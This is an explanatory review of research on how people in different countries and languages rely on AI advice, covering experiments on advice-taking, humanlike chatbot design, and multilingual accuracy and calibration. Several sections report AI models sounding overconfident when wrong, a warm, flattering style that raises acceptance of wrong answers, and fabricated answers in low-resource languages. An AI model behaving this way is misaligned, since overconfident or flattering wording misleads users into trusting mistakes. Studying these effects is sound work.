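Sakai and colleagues suggest that attitudes may explain why more Japanese asked for drafts, since Pew found that 50% of Americans but only 28% of Japanese were mainly concerned about AI. The Melbourne trust scores would have suggested the opposite result, because Japan's score was slightly lower than the United States'.

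Keeping an AI draft's wording can do harm even if nothing in it is false. Sakai and colleagues counted phrases that signal indirectness or politeness, such as apologies. With the direct draft, Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer of these per 100 words than when they wrote alone, and with the indirect draft Americans used 4.9 more. Drafts in the style more typical of a participant's own country changed the count by less than one per 100 words. A Japanese employee who sends an unusually blunt refusal to a superior might well regret it. However, nobody sent these emails. The researchers had also picked drafts that differed as much as possible in style, so everyday drafts would probably change people's writing less. Supervisors in each country would need to judge the emails to establish whether participants kept too much.

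### Tasks that are harder in one country

People take more advice on tasks they find harder. A country where participants find the task harder can therefore look more reliant than another, even when people in both treat advice the same way.

Suppose Indians and Americans both accept an AI's advice on 60% of the questions they feel unsure about and 20% of the ones they feel sure about. In a quiz on American history, Indians might be unsure about 70% of the questions and Americans about 30%. The Indians would then accept 48% of the advice and the Americans 32%. A quiz on cricket would probably reverse the result.

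In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Schultze and Chen (2025) report finding only one earlier experiment that compared advice-taking across cultures. It asked students in France and Japan questions such as what year Marilyn Monroe died and what year the Empire State Building was completed. The Japanese students took more advice and more often adopted it completely. Schultze and Chen argue that the comparison is flawed because the Japanese students' own first estimates were also much less accurate, so they may have taken more advice because they knew they needed help.

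*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) provides evidence that confidence affects the use of AI advice in several regions. Participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Asia judged works of art or spotted sarcasm, then received advice that they believed was 80% accurate. Some thought the advice came from an AI, and others thought it came from a person. The table shows the study's estimates, converted into changes in the odds that a participant used the advice at all.

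| | United States | United Kingdom | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more confidence in one's first answer | −44% | −39% | −30% |
| One standard deviation more belief that the adviser was the better kind, AI or human | +28% | +24% | +11% |

People's confidence in their own answer mattered more than their opinion of the adviser in all three places. In Asia, the estimated effect of their opinion of the adviser was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Beliefs about AI do seem to affect behaviour, but differences in how hard people find a task could easily hide this effect or be mistaken for it.

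To avoid the problem, Schultze and Chen designed a task that requires no local knowledge. Participants estimate the annual rainfall in an unnamed region from three or six imperfect measurements. They then see the estimate of a fictional colleague who has three or six other measurements of the same quality, and can revise their own. The researchers calculate

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

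If a participant first estimates 1,000 mm, sees advice of 1,200 mm and settles on 1,080 mm, the weight is 80 ÷ 200, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

In the comparison, 149 German and 142 Chinese students each made estimates for 12 regions. The task seems to have been equally hard for both groups, because their first estimates missed the average of the available measurements by about 38 mm in Germany and 39 mm in China. The Chinese students gave the advice more weight (0.44 against 0.37). German students most often ignored the advice, while Chinese students most often chose the midpoint between their first estimate and the advice.

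The ideal weight was 50% on average, because the student and the colleague had equally good information overall. Both groups therefore gave the advice too little weight, and the group that relied on it more came closer to the ideal. But the Chinese students responded less to how good the advice was. The ideal weight is the colleague's share of all the measurements, so it rises by about 17 percentage points (from 33% to 50%, or from 50% to 67%) when the colleague has six measurements instead of three. The German students raised the weight by 9 points and the Chinese students by 5. When the students themselves had six measurements instead of three, the ideal weight fell by the same 17 points. The German students reduced it by 4 points, while the Chinese students made no reliable change.

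In this task, one group relied too little on advice on average, and the other was worse at telling good advice from better advice. Comparing only the average weight each country's participants gave to advice would have missed the second difference, which matters more when some of the advice is badly wrong.

Schultze and Chen measured actual advice-taking, but the adviser wasn't an AI. They told the students that a computer simulated the colleague to behave like a typical participant. The experiment didn't test why the countries differed, but Schultze and Chen consider several explanations, including a Chinese preference for compromise, greater German discomfort with ambiguity, and a stronger wish among the Chinese students to work hard for the experimenter.

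A gap of 7 points is also small compared with the effect of changing the experiment's design. In published studies with German participants alone, the average weight of advice ranges from less than 20% to almost 80%. A difference between an Indian study and a separate American one would therefore mostly reflect their designs.

Differences in difficulty between the groups probably had little effect on the drone missions, since hardly anyone in either group is likely to have had experience with such decisions, although the Indian participants' mathematical training may have made the probabilities easier for them. Such differences are more likely to have affected the writing experiment. If the Indian participants found the essays harder to write, they had more to gain from each suggestion, and the gap between 25% and 19% may have little to do with trust.

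AI advice must be equally accurate in every country. This is hard to ensure when people use a chatbot in different languages, a problem the rainfall task avoids.

### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

The largest of these experiments, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), did include wrong advice. The participants were 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. None of these is a lower-income country. Only China and Russia are emerging economies, and their samples covered only city residents.

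Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct. They also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

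Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how behaviour varied with people's background in AI, which they measured with an index combining familiarity, experience and two quiz questions. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a case of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their view, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with slight knowledge are prone to automation bias, and the best informed are more balanced.

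However, this curve measures all switching, including cases where people let the AI correct a mistake. The percentages are also lower than they would be if the switch rate were defined to count only disagreements. The recommendations were apparently right half the time, so they should have contradicted about half of people's first answers. Participants changed 23% of their answers overall, which suggests that they switched to the AI's answer in about 46% of disagreements, as long as few people abandoned an answer that the recommendation had confirmed.

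Switching probably had little effect on average accuracy. Participants identified only 2.65 of five aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and the recommendations were no better. In the real rounds, people therefore had about as many chances to correct an error by switching as to make a new one.

A further analysis comes closer to measuring how well people chose when to switch answers. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly during practice, and counted only the switches that corrected an error or introduced one. Corrections made up about 50% of these switches among people with the least AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most. This fits the idea that knowledge of AI helps people use its advice selectively. But only 25 of roughly 9,000 participants got full marks on both quiz questions, so the estimate for people with the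 most AI background is uncertain.

Reliance also varied with people's trust in AI. Those who trusted AI the least were the least likely to take its advice, and whether the system was described as tested made little difference to them. People with above-average trust were noticeably more willing to follow a system described as tested than one described as untested. That was a sensible response to the information they had, even though the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

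Many people in Kenya and India have heard little or nothing about AI, but the curve can't be used to predict that their reliance will rise as they learn a bit about it and fall later. The experiment compared different people at one time rather than following anyone as they learned, and its regressions included country only as a control, so they compare people within countries. A country's typical level of reliance could be high or low for reasons unrelated to knowledge of AI.

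### Cultural tightness

*Cultural tightness* may be one such reason. A tight culture has strict social norms and tolerates little deviation from them. In *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (2026), Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell gave 172 managers in seven countries a short description of an imaginary situation involving a strategic decision with an AI tool. Managers in tighter cultures relied more on the AI's advice, and government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further.

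If this result is right, people may rely on AI without trusting it much. A manager might follow an AI system's recommendation because the government and senior colleagues approve of AI, and because they would have to explain ignoring the recommendation. A survey question about trust would not measure that pressure, and telling such a manager that AI makes mistakes might not reduce their reliance much.

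The evidence is thin, though. The managers made hypothetical choices with nothing at stake, and the study had only about 25 managers per country on average. The main difficulty is that tightness is a characteristic of a society and the study covered only seven societies. Adding more managers would not solve this. With seven data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and even then income or experience with AI could be the real cause.

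Researchers also disagree about whether tightness is a distinct characteristic. *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness* (2025) argues that much of it reduces to the older distinction between individualist and collectivist societies. It also questions measures based on people's general impressions of their compatriots, and points out that a society can be tight in one area of life and loose in another.

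The effect may also depend on the kind of AI. In *Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services*, Sui, Shen and Zhou analysed more than 12,000 product reviews and ran four experiments. They found that consumers in tighter cultures were less keen on AI services with humanlike features, apparently because strict norms make social interaction more stressful. The two studies don't contradict each other, because preferring a product is different from following its advice, but together they make it hard to say that people in tight cultures are simply more receptive to AI. Experiments with chatbots in ten countries test the effects of humanlike design more directly.

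### Wrong advice in lower-income and rich countries

No published experiment appears to have measured how often people accept wrong AI advice in both a lower-income country and a rich one. The table lists the experiments that recorded what people did and shows what each one lacked.

| | Lower-income country | Rich countries | Source of advice | Was some advice wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | India | OECD members | AI and human | No |
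| *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* | India | United States | AI | No right answer |
| Sakai and colleagues | None | Japan, United States | AI | No right answer |
| Schultze and Chen | None | Germany | Simulated colleague | All of it imprecise, some more than the rest |
| Horowitz and Kahn | None | United States, Japan, Sweden and others | AI and human | Yes |

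The experiment on art and sarcasm comes close to comparing overreliance across countries, since its participants expected one in five pieces of advice to be wrong and some of them lived in Asia. But it treated Asia as a single region, so its Asian participants could have lived in countries as different as Singapore and Bangladesh. It also compared what made people in each region use advice, rather than how often they accepted wrong advice.

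The missing experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose people in one country accept 30% of an AI's wrong answers and people in another accept 35%. If every response were independent, researchers would need about 1,400 wrong answers per country to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Responses from the same person tend to be similar, which raises the number. If each participant saw ten wrong answers and the correlation between one person's responses were 0.2, the study would need about 3,800 wrong answers per country, or roughly 380 participants, only slightly more than Agrawal and colleagues recruited in each group.

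Designing the experiment would be harder than recruiting participants. Researchers would have to record people's first answers and choose questions that are equally hard in both countries, with equally plausible wrong answers. They would also need participants who resemble each country's AI users, which crowdwork websites can't guarantee.

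## Humanlike chatbots tested in ten countries

Companies can make a chatbot seem more human by giving it a name and a warm tone and having it ask follow-up questions. Many AI ethicists worry that people will then trust its answers more than they should. If that happened mainly in countries where people already report high trust in AI, the same product could cause more overreliance in India than in Germany.

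Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues tested part of this argument in two experiments with 3,500 people from online panels (*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 2025). Participants chatted freely with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The first experiment compared ten countries, and the second varied the chatbot's design in six of them. All four researchers did the work at Google, which sells a rival chatbot.

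### Where the chatbot seemed most human

The first experiment had 200 participants in the United States and 100 each in Germany, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Mexico, Egypt, Nigeria, India and Indonesia. They talked with the chatbot for four to five minutes about everyday topics such as favourite foods, then rated it on a five-point scale from "completely machine-like" to "completely humanlike". Overall, 68% chose the humanlike side and 25% the machine-like side.

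The average rating was 3.98 across Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate a difference. But the groups exactly match the division between emerging and advanced economies. If the countries had ranked in random order, the six emerging economies would have had a 1 in 210 chance of taking the top six places.

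This resembles the gap in the trust surveys, but finding a chatbot humanlike is not the same as trusting it. The second experiment's country results for trust show how much each design changed trust, not how high it was to begin with, so they can't confirm that Indians trusted this chatbot more than Germans did, as the surveys would predict.

Familiarity with AI probably doesn't explain why the ratings differed. In the Melbourne–KPMG survey, the share of people who used AI at least every few months ranged from 77% to 92% in the five emerging economies that appear in both studies, and from 50% to 61% in the four advanced ones. Within the experiment, however, heavy users of AI found the chatbot no more humanlike than light users did. The chatbot may have been more enjoyable to talk to in some languages than in others. Cultural distance from the United States correlated with the ratings (r =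 0.52), but with only ten countries this could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

### The cues people noticed

As many as 90% of participants also considered the chatbot at least somewhat intelligent, 78% empathetic and 75% conscious. But when the researchers asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of people mentioned consciousness. Far more mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24%), how fast it replied (23%) or how authentic it seemed (18%).

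These percentages count complaints as well as praise, so someone who found the replies suspiciously fast counts under speed. They are also rough, because another AI model sorted the answers and matched the human coders only moderately well, and the human coders often disagreed with each other. Still, coding errors are unlikely to account for the difference between 32% and less than 0.5%.

### Four versions of one chatbot

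The second experiment turned these cues into features that the researchers could switch on and off. It had 400 participants in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Nigeria, which had the highest trust score in the Melbourne survey, was not among them. The researchers varied two sets of features:

- *Design characteristics* concerned how the chatbot looked and wrote. The humanlike setting gave it a local first name and a human emoji as its picture, and made it write informally, with emojis, pauses and replies of varying length. The plain setting gave it a robot emoji and quick, uniform, neutral replies.
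- *Conversational sociability* concerned how it treated the user. The humanlike setting made it warm and empathetic, had it ask social follow-up questions and adapted its personality to the user's style. The plain setting kept it factual.

Combining the two produced four versions, each with about 100 participants per country. None of them pretended to be human.

Turning on both sets of features raised the human-likeness rating by 0.39 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.25 to 0.52), a little more than half the difference between the two groups of countries in the first experiment. Participants were assigned versions at random, so the features must have caused the increase.

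To find out whether people also trusted the chatbot more, the researchers recorded both what participants said and what they did.

| | What people said | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Whether they trusted the chatbot, believed its information and trusted it more than other humans | How many points they sent it in a game with real money |
| Engagement | Whether they enjoyed the chat, would use the chatbot again and thought it would make a good friend | How many messages they wrote, and how long these were |

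In the game, each participant started with 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. A participant who sent 60 points and got back 90 of the resulting 180 would finish with 130.

The next table compares the most humanlike version with the plainest one in all six countries. Effects are in standard deviations, and the intervals are approximate, calculated from the published statistics.

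| Outcome | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for human-likeness | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.44 |
| Engagement in the chat | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Points sent in the trust game | 0.00 | −0.11 to 0.12 |

People wrote more to the humanlike chatbot but did not entrust it with more points, and their reported trust did not rise significantly overall. The sample was large enough to rule out even a fairly small effect on points. The finding that people wrote more is less clear, because the paper describes the measure as the number of messages in one place and their length in another. The humanlike chatbot also wrote more, which may have led people to write longer answers.

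However, the game is a poor test of overreliance. It measures whether people expect the chatbot to be generous, and the researchers told participants that it was motivated to maximise its own points. Anyone who took that literally should have sent nothing, whether or not the chatbot used emojis. The same person might still believe its answer to a factual question, such as how long cooked rice keeps.

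### Why seeming human did not raise trust

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust did not change because the design did not make the chatbot seem more capable. Participants found it more human, but their ratings of its competence and intelligence hardly changed.

A smaller experiment supports this explanation. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people, mostly students in Los Angeles, talk to chatbots that varied in warmth and competence. Going from the lowest to the highest level of competence raised trust by 2.3 points out of 7, with no clear effect on how human the chatbot seemed. The same change in warmth made the chatbot seem more human by 1.3 points but raised trust by only 0.6.

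Nearly all of that 0.6 came from the step between the lowest and middle levels of warmth. People may trust a cold chatbot less, but making a pleasant one warmer adds very little trust. GPT-4o is friendly by default, so the plain version in the six-country experiment may already have been warm enough for most people.

The result may not hold for chatbots that speak, because a voice may affect how accurate people think a chatbot is in a way that names and emojis do not. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 1,530 American adults judged a simulated chatbot's answers more accurate when it spoke them as well as showing them in writing. Whether the chatbot called itself "I" or "the system" made no consistent difference.

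### Opposite effects in Brazil and Japan

An average effect of zero across countries can hide a rise in one country and a fall in another. In Brazil, humanlike design raised reported trust and made people more engaged, more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike design characteristics but no added sociability lowered reported trust, willingness to use the chatbot again and the sense that it could be a friend. The trust effects that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues highlight in these two countries are based on what people reported rather than how many points they sent.

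If both effects are real, the same design can raise trust in one country and lower it in another. But the evidence for these country effects is much weaker than for the overall results. With about 100 people per version, each country estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.28 standard deviations. Only estimates larger than that are statistically significant, so significant estimates will tend to exaggerate the true effect. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in a single country would take about 390 people per version.

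The study also made 108 comparisons (six outcomes, three humanlike versions and six countries), of which about five would be significant by chance alone. Several outcomes moved together within each country, which is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems because the same people answered all the questions. If the 100 Brazilians who got the plain chatbot happened to be unusually hard to please, every humanlike version would look better on several measures at once. In Japan, one unusually negative group would be enough to produce the result. The researchers call the country results exploratory.

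The results also don't follow the trust rankings. India and Egypt scored higher than Brazil in the Melbourne survey, so if high trust made people more susceptible to humanlike design, the clearest increases should have been in those two countries, but the researchers single out Brazil. The samples are too small to rule out similar effects in India and Egypt, but a country's trust score doesn't seem to be a good predictor of how its people will react.

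Culture doesn't readily explain the result either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that Japanese traditions attribute spirit to objects and that Buddhist temples have held funerals for robot dogs, so one might expect Japanese people to welcome humanlike AI. They suggest that the opposite happened because familiarity with humanlike machines has made Japanese people quicker to notice inauthenticity. This is possible, but Japanese culture could have been used to explain either outcome, so it isn't much help in predicting future results.

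Even if Brazilians did come to trust the chatbot more, that trust was not necessarily misplaced. All the versions used the same underlying model, so they were presumably about equally accurate, and the extra trust would be justified if Brazilians had been underrating the chatbot before. A chat about favourite foods can't show whether they had, because it gives people few factual answers to accept or reject.

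### Warmth and wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues did measure whether a friendlier chatbot leads people to accept wrong answers, although they did not compare countries. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, and the others got one that gave the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that people chose its answer (odds ratio 2.1, 95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 3.9).

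The researchers emphasise that this effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost the same (odds ratio 1.9) and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The warm style therefore seems to have made people more agreeable in general, rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chatbot was wrong half the time, and warmth had no significant effect on people's overall accuracy. With a chatbot that was usually right, the same agreeableness might have improved their scores.

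The effect also remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person trusted chatbots. A warm style may therefore increase overreliance without raising reported trust. If so, the six-country experiment doesn't show that humanlike design is harmless, even in the countries where reported trust didn't change.

People whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of choosing a wrong answer from the chatbot. In Brazil, the smallest effect of humanlike design on trust that could have reached significance was about 0.3 standard deviations. If humanlike design raised trust by that much, and the link between trust and accepting wrong answers is causal, someone who would otherwise accept half of a chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 55% of them. They would also accept about 54% of its right answers, up from 50%.

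That effect would be modest, but it might be larger among people the six-country experiment left out. Its participants came from online panels, and the researchers excluded about a third of them, mostly for failing attention checks. Those who remained had shown that they read carefully, so they may have been harder to sway than the average chatbot user. They also talked to the chatbot only once. People who use a friendly chatbot daily for a year might come to trust it more, or might notice enough mistakes to trust it less.

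## Confident wording and model accuracy in different languages

A chatbot can be less accurate in one language than another, so a bilingual person who trusts it equally in both can trust it too much in one. For example, if a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 75% in Yoruba, a Nigerian teacher who expects 90% in both trusts it too much in Yoruba. Its wording can also differ between languages. If it tends to write "I think" in one language and "definitely" in another, users of the second language get less warning of the same mistake.

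### Certainty in five languages

*Epistemic markers* are phrases that signal certainty or doubt, such as "I think" or "it is definitely". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how well these phrases matched the accuracy of GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. In every language, each model answered the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects.

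Models rarely add epistemic markers unless someone asks for them. The researchers therefore put ten sample answers into each prompt, five that sounded certain and five that sounded unsure, using phrases suggested by speakers of the language. Three people per language then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak ("I think"), moderate ("It is most likely") or strong ("I am 100% sure it is"). For the Llama models, the researchers trained classifiers to imitate these raters. They then calculated

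overconfidence rate = strongly worded answers that were wrong ÷ all strongly worded answers

| GPT-4o | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | All answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 19% |
| French | 16% | 24% |
| German | 15% | 22% |
| Japanese | 15% | 23% |
| Mandarin | 18% | 24% |

In every language, GPT-4o was wrong less often when it sounded sure, so its wording was some guide to its accuracy. Its error rate for strongly worded answers was lower than for its answers in general by about 40% in English and about 25% in Mandarin. The Llama models were about as accurate when they sounded sure as when they hedged, so their wording was almost useless as a guide. The smaller Llama model was wrong in 38% of its strongly worded English answers and 77% of its German ones.

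GPT-4o also sounded sure more often in Mandarin. Of the answers that contained a marker, 42% were strongly worded in English and 80% in Mandarin. Multiplying these shares by the error rates for strongly worded answers (11% in English and 18% in Mandarin) gives about 5 confidently worded mistakes per 100 answers with a marker in English and 14 in Mandarin.

GPT-4o often left out the marker it was instructed to add. It included one in 89% of its French answers but only 29% of its English ones and 23% of its Mandarin ones, and the researchers discarded the rest. Every language started with the same questions, but the remaining answers cover different ones, which weakens the comparison. If the remaining English answers were to easier questions than the Mandarin ones, the true difference in overconfidence would be smaller than measured.

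Phrases that express confidence or doubt may be a poor guide to accuracy even within one language. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) tested models in English and found that a phrase that accompanied relatively accurate answers on one set of questions might not do so on another. A user who had learned how often a chatbot's "probably" was right in geography could not safely assume the same accuracy in medicine.

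### The same people in two languages

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English. Weak phrases made up 59% of its confidence markers in Japanese and about 4% in English. This matches linguists' finding that people routinely use "I think" and "maybe" in Japanese. The extra hedging might make Japanese speakers more careful about relying on the model.

To test this, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 advanced speakers of both English and Japanese, 45 of English and French, and 45 of English and German. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it. Each participant saw 30 geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Below each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use that answer or look up the question themselves later. The questions were hard enough that most people would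 have to depend on the AI's wording.

Participants chose to rely on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. Japanese speakers were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging protected them less than an English speaker might assume.

Rathi and colleagues explain this by saying that Japanese speakers discount hedges, which are too common to signal much doubt. That is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't explain why the same people also relied more on moderate and strong phrases in Japanese. They may have been more comfortable with AI answers in Japanese, for instance because it was the first language of many of them.

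This design isolates the effect of language better than a comparison of countries can. A person's choices can be written as

reliance = the person's general tendency to rely + effect of the language + chance

If researchers compare Japanese people in Japan with Americans, the first two terms both differ. The first term includes everything that makes country comparisons hard to interpret, such as income, schooling, experience with AI and reasons for joining a survey panel. When the same person answers in both languages, the first term is the same and cancels out. Rathi and colleagues also randomised the order of the languages, so practice or boredom should not favour either one.

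However, the results describe bilingual people on a crowdwork site, who may not react as people who speak only Japanese would. The 66% for English is also an average across all three groups, so the gap between it and the 79% for Japanese partly reflects differences between people. The finding that Japanese speakers relied more in Japanese is more trustworthy than the size of that gap, because it compares the same people in both languages.

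Rathi and colleagues then multiplied the reliance rate for strong wording by GPT-4o's overconfidence rate to estimate how often someone would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong. The estimates were 7.5% in English, 8.7% in French, 9.5% in German and 11.7% in Japanese. They combine people's choices on geography trivia with the model's errors on exam questions, and they apply only to strongly worded answers, which were less common in Japanese. Participants never saw a complete wrong answer, so the experiment could not measure how many errors they would have noticed.

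Ignoring the hedges may even have been sensible, because GPT-4o got 77% of the questions right in Japanese and was only slightly less accurate when it hedged. A Japanese speaker who treated "I think it's B" as a normal way of saying "It's B" would have interpreted the model about correctly. But they would have had little to help them decide which answers to check.

All three models are more than two years old, and current ones are far more accurate. The study also covered only languages with plenty of training data. English and French are official languages in many lower-income countries, but the results may not hold for Hindi or Hausa, where the models' phrasing and people's reading of it may differ.

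### Tone in more recent models

Newer evidence on wording comes from Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, which analysed 309,815 conversations from May 2026 in the 20 languages people use most with Claude. A Claude model labelled the values each reply expressed, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers then placed the replies on four scales, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

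Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour and more praise for people's ideas. They leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, for example by correcting details and asking for evidence. On a scale from openness about uncertainty to polished confidence, Indonesian replies were closest to the confident end and Dutch replies to the open end.

This matters because a warm style roughly doubled the odds that people chose a chatbot's wrong answer in one experiment. If the same effect holds in Hindi, a Hindi speaker might accept more mistakes than an English speaker who trusts AI equally. That is speculative, since Anthropic did not measure how users reacted. Its sample also consisted of subjective requests, such as feedback on a business plan, which often have no right answer. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the four scales captured only about 15%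 of the remaining variation in Claude's expressed values, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out a language bias in the labelling.

### Accuracy in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba

Models have become much more accurate in the languages of many lower-income countries, at least on tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives Claude models' scores on translated MMLU questions as percentages of their English scores. The table below combines its November 2026 figures with those from the October 2025 and June 2026 versions. Fable is the strongest of the current models in the table, and the Haiku models are the smallest and cheapest.

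| | Opus 4 (2025) | Opus 5.5 (2026) | Fable 5.2 (2026) | Haiku 3.5 (2024) | Haiku 4.5 (2025) | Haiku 5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 80.1% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 72.9% | 90.4% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 64.7% | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 96.3% | 98.5% | 46.1% | 52.7% | 87.0% |

The strongest model now scores nearly as well in other languages as in English. Even in Yoruba, Fable 5.2 scores within 2% of its English result, whereas Opus 4 fell 21% short. Haiku's Yoruba shortfall has shrunk from 54% to 13%.

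Part of the improvement may come from changes in the test. The older figures are based on professional translations of MMLU, while the newest are based on Global-MMLU, a different set of translations covering 42 languages. The newest figures also come from models run at their highest effort setting, which costs more and takes longer, so a free app might use a lower one. Haiku 3.5, unlike the later models in the table, answered without an extended thinking mode.

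Reporting accuracy as a percentage of the English score can also make differences in error rates look small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the previous version, reports an average accuracy of 94.0% across all 42 languages. If Fable 5.2 gets 94% of questions right in English, its Yoruba accuracy is 98.5% of that, or 92.6%, and its error rate rises from 6% to 7.4%, an increase of almost a quarter. If Haiku 5.5 gets 90% right in English, it gets 78.3% right in Yoruba, and its error rate more than doubles, from 10% to 21.7%.

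Results for India's languages look similarly good. Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indic languages and English. But an average can hide a low score in one language, and a clearly written exam question in Hindi is easier to interpret than a hurried message that mixes Hindi with English.

Hausa and Urdu each have tens of millions of speakers but are less well covered, and neither appears in Anthropic's table. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small model, answered 58.5% of one set of translated questions correctly in Hausa and 93.9% in English. Small models have improved a great deal since then, so the Hausa figure is useful only as a starting point.

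Model accuracy also differs between African languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes tests of several older models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. Every model did better in English than it did on average in the African languages, and translating into African languages was particularly difficult. But Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, and did much worse in Yoruba. A Kenyan using Swahili and a Nigerian using Yoruba may therefore face quite different risks, even when they use the same app for the same task.

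Model size seems to matter more than language alone. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested about 120 models on the knowledge of language needed to write simple texts for children learning to read. The leading models did very well in both English and Kiswahili (Swahili). Smaller models, which are more practical on a phone or a tight budget, struggled in both languages, and consistently more in Kiswahili.

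Cost may push services for speakers of these languages towards the smaller models. AI companies typically charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and *The African Language Tax* (2026) shows that the same text takes more tokens in African languages than in English. Yoruba needs 1.4 to 2.6 times as many, Swahili 1.3 to 2.0 times and Hausa 1.4 to 1.7 times, depending on how a model divides up text. A charity with a fixed budget could offset the extra cost by choosing a cheaper model, but the cheaper model also loses the most accuracy in Yoruba.

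### Fabricated answers

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, measured how often five open models invent facts when writing freely, which exam scores do not show. They trained software to detect unsupported statements and applied it to the models' answers in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. Fabrication was consistently more common in the languages with less training data, especially Icelandic. Up to 60% of the smallest model's answers contained at least one fabrication, and larger models generally had lower rates.

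The problem depends on how much text is available in a language rather than on national income. Icelandic, for example, is the language of a rich country. *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested six models, including GPT-4o, on conversations in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin. The models consistently fabricated little in Mandarin, and the researchers linked the worse results in other languages to a shortage of good training data.

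Both studies used models that are small or old by today's standards, and neither covered an African language. Current models score better on exams in Swahili and Yoruba, which suggests but does not show that they fabricate less in these languages too. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, and reports how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of saying it didn't know, but does not break the results down by language. Most of the company's wider tests of the model's behaviour were in English, and Anthropic acknowledges that these tests give too little weight to problems that are more common in other languages.

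### Confidence that lags behind accuracy

Lower accuracy would be less dangerous if models expressed correspondingly less confidence. *Model calibration* is how closely the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% stays well calibrated if its confidence also falls from 90% to 80%.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 25 leading open models in 14 languages. These models choose between options, such as whether a request is harmful or harmless, and attach a probability to each, rather than chatting. Companies use them inside larger systems, for example to decide when to pass a customer to a human.

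Every model answered the same questions less accurately in each of the other 13 languages than in English. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points, while confidence fell by only 1.8.

| | Change in accuracy from English | Change in confidence from English |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | −2.3 points | −0.8 points |
| Arabic | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Hindi | −4.8 points | −2.9 points |
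| Swahili | −7.3 points | −3.9 points |
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points |

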